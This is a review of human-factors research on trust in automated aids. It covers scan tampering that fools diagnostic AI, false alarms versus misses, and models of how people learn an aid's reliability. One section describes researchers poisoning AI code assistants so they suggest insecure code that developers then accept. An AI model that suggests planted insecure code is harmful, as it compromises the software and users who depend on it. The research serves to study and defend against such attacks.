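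Radar, depth soundings and bearings on landmarks do not depend on satellites, so they can expose a false position whatever its cause. The crew of the Royal Majesty needed the same check in 1995, when a loose antenna cable caused the error. The cause hardly matters while a crew is working out where the ship is. It matters more afterwards, because the receiver can be trusted again once a cable is repaired, but a spoofer may still be transmitting.

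### Radiologists and tampered scans

People can detect a false signal by checking it against a landmark or runway light that the attacker has not altered. Radiologists often lack such a check because they judge an AI's diagnosis by looking at the same image the AI received.

*CT-GAN* (2019) describes an experiment with three radiologists, who had between two and seven years of experience. They diagnosed 80 lung scans without knowing that software had added cancers to 30 of them and removed cancers from another 30. On the 20 genuine scans, 59 of their 60 diagnoses were right. On the 60 altered scans, 10 of 180 were. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings where the software had added it and missed it in 81 of 90 where the software had removed it. (The paper's own summary, which also covers an AI, gives success rates of 99.2% for added cancers and 95.8% for removed ones, the latter higher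 than the patient-by-patient results imply.)

An AI that had won a million-dollar competition in lung cancer screening did no better. It was right about all 20 unaltered scans but only four of the 60 altered ones. A hospital that used the AI and a radiologist to check each other would have gained almost nothing, because both would have examined the same altered scans. When the researchers asked about the scans afterwards, only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was some noise where a cancer had been.

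The radiologists described what was in the images, so none of this means that they read the scans badly. Three-quarters of the scans were fakes, which would be very unlikely in a hospital, but the radiologists did not know this, so it probably had little effect on their performance.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) carried out a similar study on mammograms, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. Their software altered 363 images that a diagnostic AI had classified correctly, and the AI then misdiagnosed 251 of them (69%). It was wrong about 42 of the 44 images with a cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with one added.

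Five breast radiologists tried to tell altered images from genuine ones. They recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images. Experience did not seem to help. The three radiologists with 12 to 14 years in breast imaging recognised 29%, 35% and 51%, and the one with seven years recognised 71%.

The task was easier than real work because these radiologists were looking for fakes and did not have to make a diagnosis, but it was also harder because they had no medical history or earlier mammograms. A doctor with those records should be suspicious if a tumour vanishes between two visits without treatment, however convincing the newer image is.

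### Programmers and a poisoned assistant

Checking is easier for a programmer, who can read every line that an assistant proposes. Oh and colleagues tested whether this protects programmers. They gave 30 professional developers, including 12 security experts, three short tasks: encrypting personal data, querying a database and looking up internet addresses. One group used a ChatGPT-style assistant that wrote code from a description, another used a tool that completed lines as they typed, and a third had no AI tool. The researchers had poisoned both tools to suggest insecure code, without telling the participants.

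Depending on the task, 70% to 90% of the developers using the ChatGPT-style assistant accepted the poisoned code, and 70% to 100% produced a vulnerable program. With the completion tool, 30% to 80% did. The code worked, so running it would not have revealed the problem. To catch it, a developer had to know what secure code looks like and think to check for it.

In a separate survey of 238 people, mostly computer science students, only 12% usually trusted code from ChatGPT-style tools, compared with 51% for completion tools. Yet people in the laboratory followed bad advice more often when it came from ChatGPT-style tools. The survey and the laboratory study had different participants, but the contrast fits the general finding that reliance does not simply follow trust. A complete block of code is easy to paste in, whereas a completion tool leaves the developer to write the lines in between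 and perhaps notice something wrong.

Few people in the survey were ready to catch such an error. Only 8% found the flaws in both short test programs. Of those who answered a follow-up email, 92% had not heard of poisoning attacks. People who reported security experience trusted AI-written code more than others did, possibly because they expected to spot any problem.

No group in the experiment used an unpoisoned assistant, and some of the developers might have ended up with insecure code even with one. Oh and colleagues cite a study by Pearce and colleagues in which about 40% of the programs that GitHub Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable, though the researchers had not poisoned it. The results of the experiment show that developers often accept insecure suggestions, but they don't show that deliberately planted flaws are harder to catch than ordinary mistakes. The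 assistants also date from 2023. Current ones make fewer mistakes but write far more code at a time, which leaves more for a person to check.

### Attacks on trust itself

An attacker may also want to change how much people rely on an aid. An attacker who can get pilots to switch off a working collision-avoidance system doesn't need to break it.

*Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) studies this with a computer model of a person that must find a target in an aerial image. The model can choose help from an automated assistant, which points the way immediately but is right only 70% of the time, or from a human commander, who is always right but takes five seconds to answer.

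For each choice, the model stores the information available, the helper chosen and the outcome. An experience from t time units ago adds 1/√t to the strength of a memory, so an experience from 100 units ago adds a tenth as much as one from 1 unit ago. The model averages the outcomes of similar past cases, giving more weight to stronger memories, and picks the helper with the shorter expected search. Without any attack, its choices resembled those of the 16 people whose data the researchers had used to develop it.

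Lebiere and colleagues then changed the reliability of one helper and counted how often the model still chose the commander. In one version of the task, the model knew only how old the assistant's data were:

| Simulated change | Commander chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| Assistant's reliability cut from 70% to 63%, with failures spread over the session | 40% |
| The same number of failures, all in the first third | 49% |
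| Assistant more reliable in the first third | 16% |
| Commander less reliable in the first third | 10% |

Failures reduced reliance on the assistant most when they came early. Concentrating failures in the middle third had about the same effect as spreading them out, so the larger effect of early failures was not due to their concentration. When failures came early, the model had few successes to offset them. It also relied on the commander more often afterwards, which gave it fewer chances to observe the assistant's successes.

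The attacks in the last two rows increase reliance on the assistant, either by making it look better than it is or by spoiling the alternative. Both led the model to keep using the assistant when it was likely to be wrong. The paper's text describes a marked fall in the model's estimate of the assistant's reliability after early failures, but the table of estimates shows no fall, so the choices in the simulation are clearer evidence than the estimates.

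Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, consider an attacker who wants people to accept wrong advice. Each error that users notice makes them less willing to follow the next piece of advice, which limits how much wrong advice they accept. Suppose a user follows 90% of an aid's advice at first, and each error lowers that rate by a third. The expected number of accepted errors is then 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.27 and so on, which never exceeds 2.7, however many errors the attacker causes. In Fan and colleagues' simulations, more frequent attacks were not always more effective, and their timing also mattered.

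The limit holds only if the user finds out about the errors. A pilot learns within seconds that a warning of an intruding aircraft was false, but a programmer may not learn for years that a piece of code was insecure. In the meantime, each program that runs properly looks like another success. Trust can also recover between errors, and then the total has no such limit.

The best time to attack differs between the two models because the attackers have different aims. Someone who wants people to abandon an aid does best to attack before they trust it, while someone who wants them to accept a serious error does best to wait until they do. The attack results in both papers come only from simulations, and few researchers seem to have tried attacking real people's trust. Fan and colleagues searched 9,275 papers on attacks against AI from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that dealt meaningfully with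 human factors.

### The cost of suspicion

Making people more suspicious is an obvious defence, but it can also lead them to reject good advice. In *Under pressure*, Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023) recruited 38 people to ride in a simulated automated car while doing a word search, and 37 completed the study. On one trip, the car's indicators stopped showing on the screens as it overtook another vehicle. On another, a ransom demand that included the participant's name and asked for £200 in Bitcoin filled the central screen. The car drove properly throughout and never prompted anyone to take over.

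Six people took control after the silent failure and nine after the ransom demand, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference was clearer for the word search, which 32 people resumed after the silent failure and 24 after the ransom demand. Drivers who took over steered less steadily than the automation, and one crashed about four seconds after the ransom demand appeared.

That driver would have been safer not taking over. But the decision was reasonable, because a person who sees that someone has broken into the screen cannot rule out that the intruder has also reached the steering. The experiment also doesn't show that people react more strongly to malice than to a fault, because the attack was much easier to notice than the fault. Of the six who took over after the silent failure, only one reported noticing the missing indicators. A fair comparison would need an equally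 conspicuous error message caused by an ordinary fault.

Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, separated the effect of an attack from the effect of being suspicious. Their pilots approached Munich in a simulator and had to turn 3.8 nautical miles before a radio beacon. For one group, the needle that points to the beacon swung round at 8 miles, as if the aircraft had already passed it. Each pilot flew the approach once with no warning, and once after a controller had said that the aircraft might be under a cyberattack. The controller did not say which system was affected and allowed no questions. Twenty-one of the 22 pilots provided usable results. The table shows how many turned too early:

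| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| False beacon signal | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Normal beacon signal | 0 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

The warning seems to have helped three pilots when it was true and misled three when it was false, but with so few pilots, neither change is statistically significant. The attack itself had a clearer effect, with 9 wrong turns in 20 flights compared with 3 in 22 without it. Gontar and colleagues report that this difference is significant (p = 0.04), but they treated two flights by the same pilot as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The pilots under attack averaged about 6,100 hours of flying experience, compared with 950 for the others, so inexperience cannot explain why they did worse.

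A false warning also drew pilots' attention away from the basic flight instruments. Pilots spent about 60% of their viewing time on these instruments when there was no attack and no warning, 39% after a false warning, and 35% during an attack without a warning. Their self-rated workload rose from 24 out of 100 to 37 after a false warning, compared with 42 when the warning was true.

If these error rates were exact, the vague warning would prevent 30 wrong turns per 100 flights under attack and cause 27 per 100 normal flights. It would reduce errors overall only if p × 0.30 > (1 − p) × 0.27, where p is the probability of an attack, which means p must be above about 47%. One more or one fewer pilot error would move this threshold considerably, but real attacks are so rare that a controller would need strong evidence of one before the warning did more good than harm. A warning that named the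 beacon might do better because pilots could keep trusting their other information.

The radiologists still had difficulty detecting tampering once they knew about it. In the second part of the *CT-GAN* experiment, the researchers explained the attack to the three radiologists and asked them to find the alterations in 20 new scans. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 70% for added cancers but was still 90% for removed ones. The radiologists correctly identified 2 of 30 removals, and reported a removal 5 times out of 23 where there had been none.

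Zhou and colleagues tried training their five radiologists by showing them 100 pairs of genuine and altered mammograms, with the differences marked in a third image, and then tested them again. One radiologist improved from 51% to 65% at recognising altered images but fell from 65% to 49% at recognising genuine ones. This radiologist had become more suspicious without getting better at telling the images apart. In signal detection terms, d′ stayed at about 0.4 and only the threshold moved. Another did improve, rising from 35% to 51% on altered images and dropping only from 100% to 97% on genuine ones. A third became worse at recognising genuine images with no gain on altered ones, and the least experienced fell from 44% to 27% on altered images.

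Zhou and colleagues accept some extra false alarms because a further check does less harm than a missed attack. Whether this is right depends on how common attacks are. Half the images in their test were fakes. Suppose instead that one scan in 1,000 is fake, and that a well-trained radiologist recognises half of the fakes and wrongly suspects 3% of genuine scans. In 100,000 scans, the radiologist would catch 50 fakes and suspect 2,997 genuine scans, so about one suspicion in 60 would be correct. This may be acceptable if each suspicion leads to a quick comparison with the scanner's original file, but if it leads to a repeat scan or a delayed operation, the false alarms could do more harm than the tampering.

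Training might work better if people practised telling false data from real data instead of only learning that attacks exist. Hagl and colleagues built such exercises for air traffic controllers in Malmö, using a simulator that produces six types of attack. The French civil aviation authority, DGAC, worked with its Israeli counterpart and the airline ASL Airlines France on an experiment to test whether pilots need cybersecurity training. Trainers would have to measure how often people reject real warnings as well as how often they accept false ones, since a course that taught pilots to reject every warning would get a perfect score on the false ones.

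A hospital scanner can attach a digital signature to each image, a code that no longer matches if anyone changes the image afterwards. The hospital's software can then check every scan automatically, even when nobody suspects tampering, and radiologists can trust the ones that pass without searching them for signs of forgery. A signature cannot detect data falsified before the scanner signed the image, so it protects against tampering on the hospital's network but not inside the scanner.

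## How the kind of error and knowledge of its cause affect reliance

The pilots who received false collision warnings had good reason to doubt the next one. But 11 of the 30 switched the system off completely, so they also lost its warnings about real aircraft. Users of an aid that detects events get information from its silence as well as its alarms, and one may be more accurate than the other.

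Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and staying at ease while the aid is silent "reliance". This sense of reliance is narrower than the usual one, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines both by behaviour alone, so a pilot who is simply too busy to respond to an alarm still counts as not complying.

### Alarms and silence

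Suppose two aids each monitor 1,000 cases, 100 of which involve an event, and each makes 50 errors. The first gives 50 false alarms and misses nothing, so 100 of its 150 alarms are true (67%) and its silence is always correct. The second misses 50 events and gives no false alarms, so its alarms are always true and its silence is correct in 900 of 950 cases (95%). Both aids are 95% reliable, but people should use them differently. A user of the first should check every alarm and do other work while the aid is silent, whereas a user of the second should act on every alarm immediately and keep checking for missed events while it is silent.

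Joachim Meyer, who drew the distinction, therefore argued that false alarms should reduce compliance and misses should reduce reliance on silence. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each student did a tracking task with a joystick while monitoring a hard-to-read gauge. In half the trials the gauge left its safe range, and the student had to press a button. Some students had no aid and some had a perfect one. The rest had an aid that was correct in 48 of 80 trials, and they knew which kind of error it would make.

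| | Aid that gave false alarms | Aid that missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were true | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Silent trials with no failure | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Time to respond to a true alarm | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| Tracking error before any alarm or failure | 243 | 182 |
| Aid's errors that students accepted | 35% | 5% |
| Students' sensitivity (d′) | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Misses reduced students' reliance on the aid's silence but not on its alarms. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alarms as quickly as students with a perfect aid (0.41 seconds). They kept watching the gauge, which let them catch 95% of the failures the aid missed but made their tracking worse.

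False alarms affected both behaviours. Students whose aid gave false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with a perfect aid, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also tracked much worse, even in trials where the alarm never sounded and nothing went wrong. Their aid never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. In an earlier eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, pilots flying a simulated drone behaved similarly. Frequent false alarms drew their attention to the instruments the aid was monitoring and away from their other tasks.

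Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. Frequent alarms may be distracting. False alarms are also more conspicuous than misses, so they may make people think the whole aid is poor. Finally, students may have looked at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm, which would have been sensible because the alarm sounded in 72 of 80 trials and was false in almost half of these. The researchers doubt this last explanation because the students then responded slowly, but the students could have looked early and still checked again after the alarm.

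In an experiment by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, sixty students searched blurred images for the digit 3, as if they were screening luggage. Two seconds before each image appeared, a red cue indicated a threat or a green cue indicated none, so students could not inspect the image before seeing the cue. For half the students, 90% of green cues were correct, and the accuracy of red cues was either 75% or 95%. For the other half, 90% of red cues were correct and the accuracy of green cues varied.

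The accuracy of green cues had no detectable effect on how students responded to red ones. But students whose red cues were only 75% accurate disregarded the green cues too, although 90% of those were correct. Conspicuousness can't easily explain this, because the two cues were equally visible and students learned after every trial whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the aid makes them stop trusting its all-clear. Students lost 10 points for either error, so if this explanation is right, they brought the fear with them. With only 15 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of green cue accuracy on compliance.

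Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, found a clearer separation between the two behaviours. The 125 participants, who also had a tracking task and received feedback after every trial, adjusted their response to alarms according to how often alarms were right, and their response to silence according to how often silence was right. The two behaviours are therefore at least partly distinct. Misses did not clearly reduce compliance in any of these three experiments, but false alarms reduced reliance on silence in two of them. This is a further drawback of the very low alarm thresholds that designers of safety systems tend to choose. Besides slowing people's response to alarms, false alarms can make them keep watching things that the aid is monitoring well.

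### Errors that people overlook

The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment caught nearly all of their aid's misses, but they had only one gauge to watch and knew that the aid would miss failures. People do worse when they have more to monitor. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people supervised several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they overlooked more errors of both kinds when their workload was high. A false alarm directs the user to the error, whereas a user can notice a miss only if they are already looking at the right display.

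Participants also divided their attention about equally among the displays and were about as good at catching errors on one as on another. If each display handled the same number of events, the least reliable one would produce 60% of the errors, and an ideal supervisor would watch it the most. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people start by trusting or distrusting a system as a whole. People may therefore fail to watch a sensor more closely when it degrades, though the experiment compared displays with different reliabilities and did not degrade a sensor.

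How an aid presents its advice also affects whether people notice its errors. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023) gave 56 students an augmented-reality headset, which adds images to the wearer's view of the real world. The students studied a picture of a target object for five seconds and then looked for it among 48 similar objects in a room. Sometimes an arrow in the headset pointed to the target, sometimes a small map showed where it was, and sometimes the picture stayed in view. For half the students, the aid was wrong in 17% of trials. In those trials a similar object had replaced the target, and the correct response was to report the target absent.

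The arrow was the best aid when it was right, but accuracy fell from 89% to 13% when it was wrong. With the picture, accuracy fell from 80% to 43%. The map did about as badly as the arrow when it was wrong. Students could compare an object with the picture, but with the arrow or the map they had to compare it with their memory. The difference is partly due to the experiment's design, because in the "wrong" trials the arrow pointed to a wrong object, whereas the picture still showed the right object, which was missing.

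Even so, the arrow was better overall. With 17% of cues wrong, its average accuracy works out at about 76%, compared with 74% for the picture and 65% without any aid. If accuracy within each kind of trial stayed the same, the picture would overtake the arrow once about 23% of cues were wrong. An aid whose sensors get worse in fog could exceed that error rate without any change in its display, which would make a compelling arrow the wrong choice.

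### Errors that look easy to avoid

Some errors damage trust more because the user would not have made them. In two experiments by Madhavan and colleagues (2006), people searched for targets with an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets either only in easy trials or only in difficult ones. People who saw it fail in easy trials trusted it less than people who saw it fail in difficult ones, and disagreed with it more often in difficult trials. They also became more willing to report a target and performed worse overall. The second experiment included false alarms, which had much the same effect as misses.

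The inference these people made works reasonably well for human colleagues, since someone who fails at easy tasks will usually fail at hard ones. It works less well for machines, because tasks that are easy for people may be hard for machines. Suppose an aid is right in 90% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, while its user is right in 98% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. If the two kinds of case are equally common, the user does best to ignore the aid in easy cases and follow it in hard ones, and will be right 89% of the time. A user who concludes from the aid's errors in easy cases that it is useless, and always ignores it, will be right 79% of the time.

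An aid's error may look more avoidable to a user who had the right answer without it. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 participants tried to recognise images they had seen earlier, received an aid's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. Trust fell further when the final answer was wrong, and marginally further when the participant had been right before seeing the advice. An error's consequences also matter outside the laboratory. *Understanding Is Key*, a study of trust in a real automated system, notes that operators who are already overloaded are more likely to stop using automation if its mistakes give them more problems.

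An algorithm that ignores relevant context is especially likely to make errors that look easy to avoid. A recommendation to take a particular road looks absurd to an ambulance controller who has just heard on the radio that the road is closed. The controller might then distrust the aid's advice about traffic as well, although the aid may have much more information about traffic than the controller. This is an inference from Madhavan and colleagues' results, because they varied how hard the targets were to see, not what information the aid had.

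### Telling people why an aid errs

If people reject a good aid because its errors seem inexplicable, explaining why it might err should help. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain at Fort Sill, an American army base. The students initially considered their automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it err, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might make mistakes. The explanation increased trust and reliance "even when the trust was unwarranted".

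An explanation that only makes errors seem more excusable will help users of a good aid and harm users of a bad one. Suppose the user alone is right 70% of the time and at first accepts 60% of an aid's advice, whether right or wrong, and an explanation raises that acceptance rate to 80%. The user's accuracy then rises from 82% to 86% if the aid is right 90% of the time, but falls from 58% to 54% if the aid is right only half the time.

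An explanation would help in both cases only if it let the user tell which advice is likely to be wrong. For example, a student who learns that an aid confuses shadows with soldiers can look for shadows. Learning that the software is still under development might make the errors easier to forgive, but it wouldn't help the student spot them. Dzindolet and colleagues' result shows that knowing a cause can change how much people rely on an aid without making that reliance more appropriate.

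Telling people how often an aid errs can have a similar effect. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people to find mines in sonar images with an aid that was 83% reliable. In one set of trials, the aid gave false alarms in 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. In another, it gave false alarms in 24% and missed 10%. They told only half the participants about the false-alarm rates.

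Participants who knew the rates trusted the aid more (p = 0.04). They were about equally ready to report a mine in both sets, whereas uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid gave more false alarms. But the informed participants were no better at telling mines from other objects. Participants were right in 81% to 82% of trials with the aid and, after some practice, in 84% of trials without it, so the informed participants placed more trust in an aid that did not improve their performance.

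The instructions also overstated how often the aid gave false alarms. They told participants to expect them in 24% of trials in the second set, but the true figure was 12% because half the images contained a mine. Knocton and colleagues still found greater trust among the people who received this information. Openness about an aid's errors may increase people's trust in it, even if the errors sound frequent.

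### Whether an operator needs to know the cause

One contributor to the dispute over automation failures argued that operators often do not need to know the cause. When automation fails in flight, the crew must first stabilize the aircraft and keep it stable, often by switching the automation off and doing its work by hand. At that point it makes no difference whether the fault is in the software or in the machinery it controls. Once the aircraft is stable, the crew can decide what to do next if there is time. Crews commonly leave the automation off until maintenance staff can examine it.

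This is convincing when the same response is safe whatever the cause. A crew that has lost reliable airspeed can fly by pitch and thrust whether the probes are iced up or broken. But sometimes the first response depends on the cause. A pilot should lower the nose after a true stall warning, but doing so after a false one can be dangerous close to the ground. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that on each of the two Boeing 737 MAX flights that crashed, one bad sensor set off a false stall warning and other alarms, which forced the pilots to choose between several checklists. If the pilots had known that one sensor was causing all the alarms, they could have dealt with a single problem.

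Operators may also need to know which function has failed before they can switch it off. Van Paassen and colleagues describe a Turkish Airlines flight on which the automatic throttle wrongly entered its landing mode and reduced power. The autopilot meanwhile held the aircraft on its descent path, and the aircraft stalled. Switching off the autopilot alone would not have restored power.

The cause becomes more important when the user has to decide whether to trust the next output. Suppose an aid is normally right 95% of the time, its user alone is right 80% of the time, and the aid has just made an obvious error. If the cause has passed, as when a car's camera has come out of low sun, the aid is 95% reliable again and the user should keep following it. If a sensor has broken and the aid is now right only half the time, the user should ignore it. A user who can't tell should follow the aid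 as long as

0.95 × (1 − q) + 0.50 × q > 0.80

where q is the probability that the fault is a lasting one. This means that q must be below one in three. The same error can therefore justify opposite decisions, depending on what the user believes about its cause.

This calculation does not apply to missing context, which makes the aid wrong only in some cases. It also does not apply to tampering, because an attacker can wait for an important decision before interfering. After tampering, the safest course is to check important advice against a source the attacker can't reach, even if the aid seems to have recovered.

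Leaving the aid off until somebody has examined it would avoid these judgements. That works for an airline, which has maintenance staff and pilots who can usually fly without the failed system. It works less well for a doctor or programmer who gets another piece of advice a minute later and has nobody to examine the aid. They need to know whether the problem is likely to recur and in which cases, but not which line of code is at fault. A good display could provide some of this information without a full diagnosis. With a warning that the airspeed data are invalid, of the kind Mumaw recommends, a crew would know what to disregard even if the warning did not identify ice as the cause.

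### Which errors each source tends to produce

A user might also try to infer the source of an aid's errors from their pattern. The table shows the patterns to expect and where each expectation comes from.

| Source | Likely errors | The next output | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensor | More false alarms and more misses | Unreliable until conditions improve | Calculated from signal detection theory |
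| Biased sensor | Mostly false alarms if it reads too high, mostly misses if too low | Wrong in the same direction until someone corrects it | Calculated from signal detection theory |
| Missing context | The same error whenever the missing fact matters | Reliable in other cases | Inferred from how such algorithms work |
| Tampering | Whichever errors suit the attacker | Past outputs are a poor guide | Inferred from what an attacker can control |

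A single error can't identify its source because these patterns overlap too much, and a false alarm could come from any of the four sources. Several errors together are more informative. False alarms that all involve the same kind of case suggest missing context, while a mix of false alarms and misses that begins with heavy rain suggests noise. However, an attacker could imitate either pattern.

Together, the table and the experiments suggest that if a sensor reads too high, users will respond to its alarms more slowly and perhaps also stop trusting it when no alarm sounds. If it reads too low, they might keep trusting it, because people often overlook misses.

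The experiments measured how people reacted to each kind of error, but linking those reactions to the error's source is an inference. The researchers decided when the aid would err, and participants had no fog, missing fact or intruder to discover. The simulated car trips compared an attack (a ransom demand) with a fault (a silent indicator failure), but the attack was far easier to notice. A direct test would show two groups identical errors in the same order, tell one group that rain had affected the sensor and the other that someone had tampered with it, and compare how often each group followed the aid's later advice.

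## How people notice that an aid has become less reliable

When an aid gives wrong advice, the error may be of a kind it has always made occasionally, or a sign that it has become less reliable. Users can't see its reliability directly, so they have to infer from individual correct and incorrect outputs whether it has changed.

A small drop in reliability is hard to notice, even for someone who keeps a perfect count. Suppose an aid has been right 95% of the time and may have dropped to 90%. In 20 cases, it would average one error at the old rate and two at the new one. A user who becomes suspicious after two errors in 20 cases would detect 61% of such drops, but would wrongly suspect an unchanged aid 26% of the time. In 200 cases, the averages are 10 and 20 errors, and a user who becomes suspicious at 15 would detect about 90% of drops and wrongly suspect an unchanged aid about 8% of the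 time. Waiting for 200 cases makes the judgement more accurate, but a degraded aid makes about ten extra errors in the meantime. A drop to 50% would be obvious much sooner, with about ten errors in the first 20 cases.

Even a perfect count wouldn't reveal an attacker who concentrates the aid's usual number of errors in the critical cases.

### Experiments with unannounced shifts

In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024), Strickland, Farrell and colleagues analysed three experiments in which 260 students classified ships with an automated aid. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues had already reported two of the experiments in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (2022). For each ship, the student applied a set of rules to information on a chart to assign it to one of six types, such as cargo vessel. The student rated their confidence,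 saw the aid's classification and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the right answer and used a slider to estimate how likely the aid was to be correct next time.

The aid's reliability changed as follows:

| Experiment and group | Cases 1–40 | Cases 41–80 | Cases 81–120 | Cases 121–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, high start | 90% | 75% | 75% | – |
| One, low start | 60% | 75% | 75% | – |
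| Two, high start | 95% | 55% | 95% | 55% |
| Two, low start | 55% | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| Two, constant | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Three, temporary drop | 90% | 70%, 50% or 30% | 90% | 90% |

Nobody told the students about the shifts. Those in the third experiment knew that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past, but the others also had to work out its starting reliability.

On average, the students' estimates moved towards the true reliability, but they lagged behind it and never quite reached it. The estimates depended heavily on the aid's latest output, dropping after an error and rising after a correct classification. That reaction was mistaken in this task because the researchers had fixed the number of errors in each small block of cases (for example, exactly one in ten when the aid was 90% reliable). An error therefore made another one less likely in the next few cases. In real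 work the same reaction often makes sense, because an error may be the first sign that a sensor has iced up.

Hutchinson and colleagues also found that students who had been through a period of low reliability gave lower estimates of the aid's reliability even after it became highly reliable again. Students were more likely to accept the aid's advice when they thought it was more reliable than they were. But low reliability weakened the link between how reliable they thought the aid was and how often they accepted its advice. If an aid performed badly for a week, an employer who then asked staff how reliable they thought it was might therefore learn little about how much they were using it.

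### The delta rule

To find out how the students formed their estimates, Strickland and colleagues fitted several models of learning to each person's series of ratings. One of them, the delta rule, is common in research on learning:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the outcome and what the person expected. Applying the rule repeatedly produces an average of past outcomes in which recent ones count most.

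With a learning rate of 0.1 and an estimate of 90%, a correct output raises the estimate to 91% and an error lowers it to 81%. An error moves the estimate nine times as far because it is more surprising, but a 90% reliable aid is right nine times for every error, so the estimate stays at 90% on average. The rule could help explain the finding in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* that an aid's failures changed people's trust more than its successes did. Under this rule, people who expect the aid to be right more often than not would react this way even without any special aversion to errors.

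Suppose the estimate is 90% when the aid's reliability suddenly drops to 50%. Each case then closes a tenth of the remaining gap on average, so the expected estimate after n cases is

0.50 + 0.40 × 0.9ⁿ

After ten cases, the user's estimate of the aid's reliability is still about 64%. A user who is right 70% of the time alone, and who follows the aid whenever it seems more reliable than that, will typically keep following it for about seven cases after the drop. If the aid later recovers from 50% to 90%, the user will also take about seven cases to start following it again.

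A higher learning rate would shorten this delay, but it would also make the estimate jump around when nothing had changed:

| Learning rate | Estimate after one error, starting from 90% | Expected estimate ten cases after a drop from 90% to 50% | Typical random variation if reliability stays at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 87% | 79% | ±4 points |
| 0.10 | 81% | 64% | ±7 points |
| 0.35 | 59% | 51% | ±14 points |

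The best rate is low for an aid whose reliability hardly ever changes and high for one whose reliability changes often and by a lot.

A low learning rate might also explain why bad periods have lasting effects. At a rate of 0.03, a person's estimate of the aid's reliability that starts at 90% falls to about 62% during 40 cases at 50% reliability. If the aid then returns to 90%, the estimate is still only about 82% after another 40 cases. The person would seem to hold a grudge, although they weigh good and bad outcomes by the same rule.

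### Learning at two speeds

The delta rule fitted the students' ratings fairly well, but Strickland and colleagues found that it couldn't reproduce both the strong effect of the latest output and the slow movement of the estimates over dozens of cases. A learning rate high enough to reproduce the strong effect made the estimates move too quickly.

The "two-kernel" version of the delta rule did better. It assumes that people keep two estimates, a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high learning rate. They normally report the slow estimate, but if the two differ by more than a threshold, they infer that something has changed and report the fast one.

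In the group whose aid started at 95% reliability, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the average threshold was 30 percentage points. If a person with these values starts with both estimates at 90%, an error lowers the slow estimate to 87% and the fast one to just under 59%. The gap is slightly below the threshold, so the person reports 87%. A second error in a row lowers the estimates to 85% and 38%, and the person reports 38%. If the next output is correct, the gap shrinks to 25 points and the person reports 85%. The two-speed rule can therefore produce a sharp drop in confidence that soon reverses, as well as a slow loss of confidence if errors keep coming.

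One of the competing models, a Bayesian one, assumes that the aid's reliability never changes. It counts every past case equally, so each new case changes its estimate less than the one before. After 40 cases with 36 correct, someone who began with no opinion would estimate the reliability at 88%, and ten more cases with only five correct would lower this to 81%. If they had instead seen 400 cases with 360 correct, the same ten cases would lower the estimate by only about one point. A long good record would leave a user who learned this way poorly prepared for a sudden failure or a cyberattack. Strickland and colleagues point out that responding strongly to recent events protects people against this.

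In another model, people keep their estimate until they have enough evidence that it is wrong, then change it in one large step. In three others, people draw on particular memories, such as one past case or what happened after similar runs of successes and errors. The baseline is a model in which people learn nothing.

The comparison favoured models that fit the ratings well with few parameters. The two-speed rule ranked first in seven of the eight groups. It ranked second in the eighth, but first once the researchers excluded one student with unusual answers.

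The model that best describes a group may not describe everyone in it. For 83% of the students, the ratings clearly favoured one model. Depending on the group, one of the two delta rules was best for 26% to 61% of these students, the stepwise model for 9% to 37%, and the Bayesian model for at most 9%. Between 7% and 47% showed no sign of learning, with the highest share in the group where reliability dropped only from 90% to 70% and then recovered. Some of these students may not have tried, since they were taking part for course credit.

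These differences matter for systems that adjust to a user's trust, because a program that assumes users learn gradually would misjudge someone who ignores four errors and abandons the aid after the fifth.

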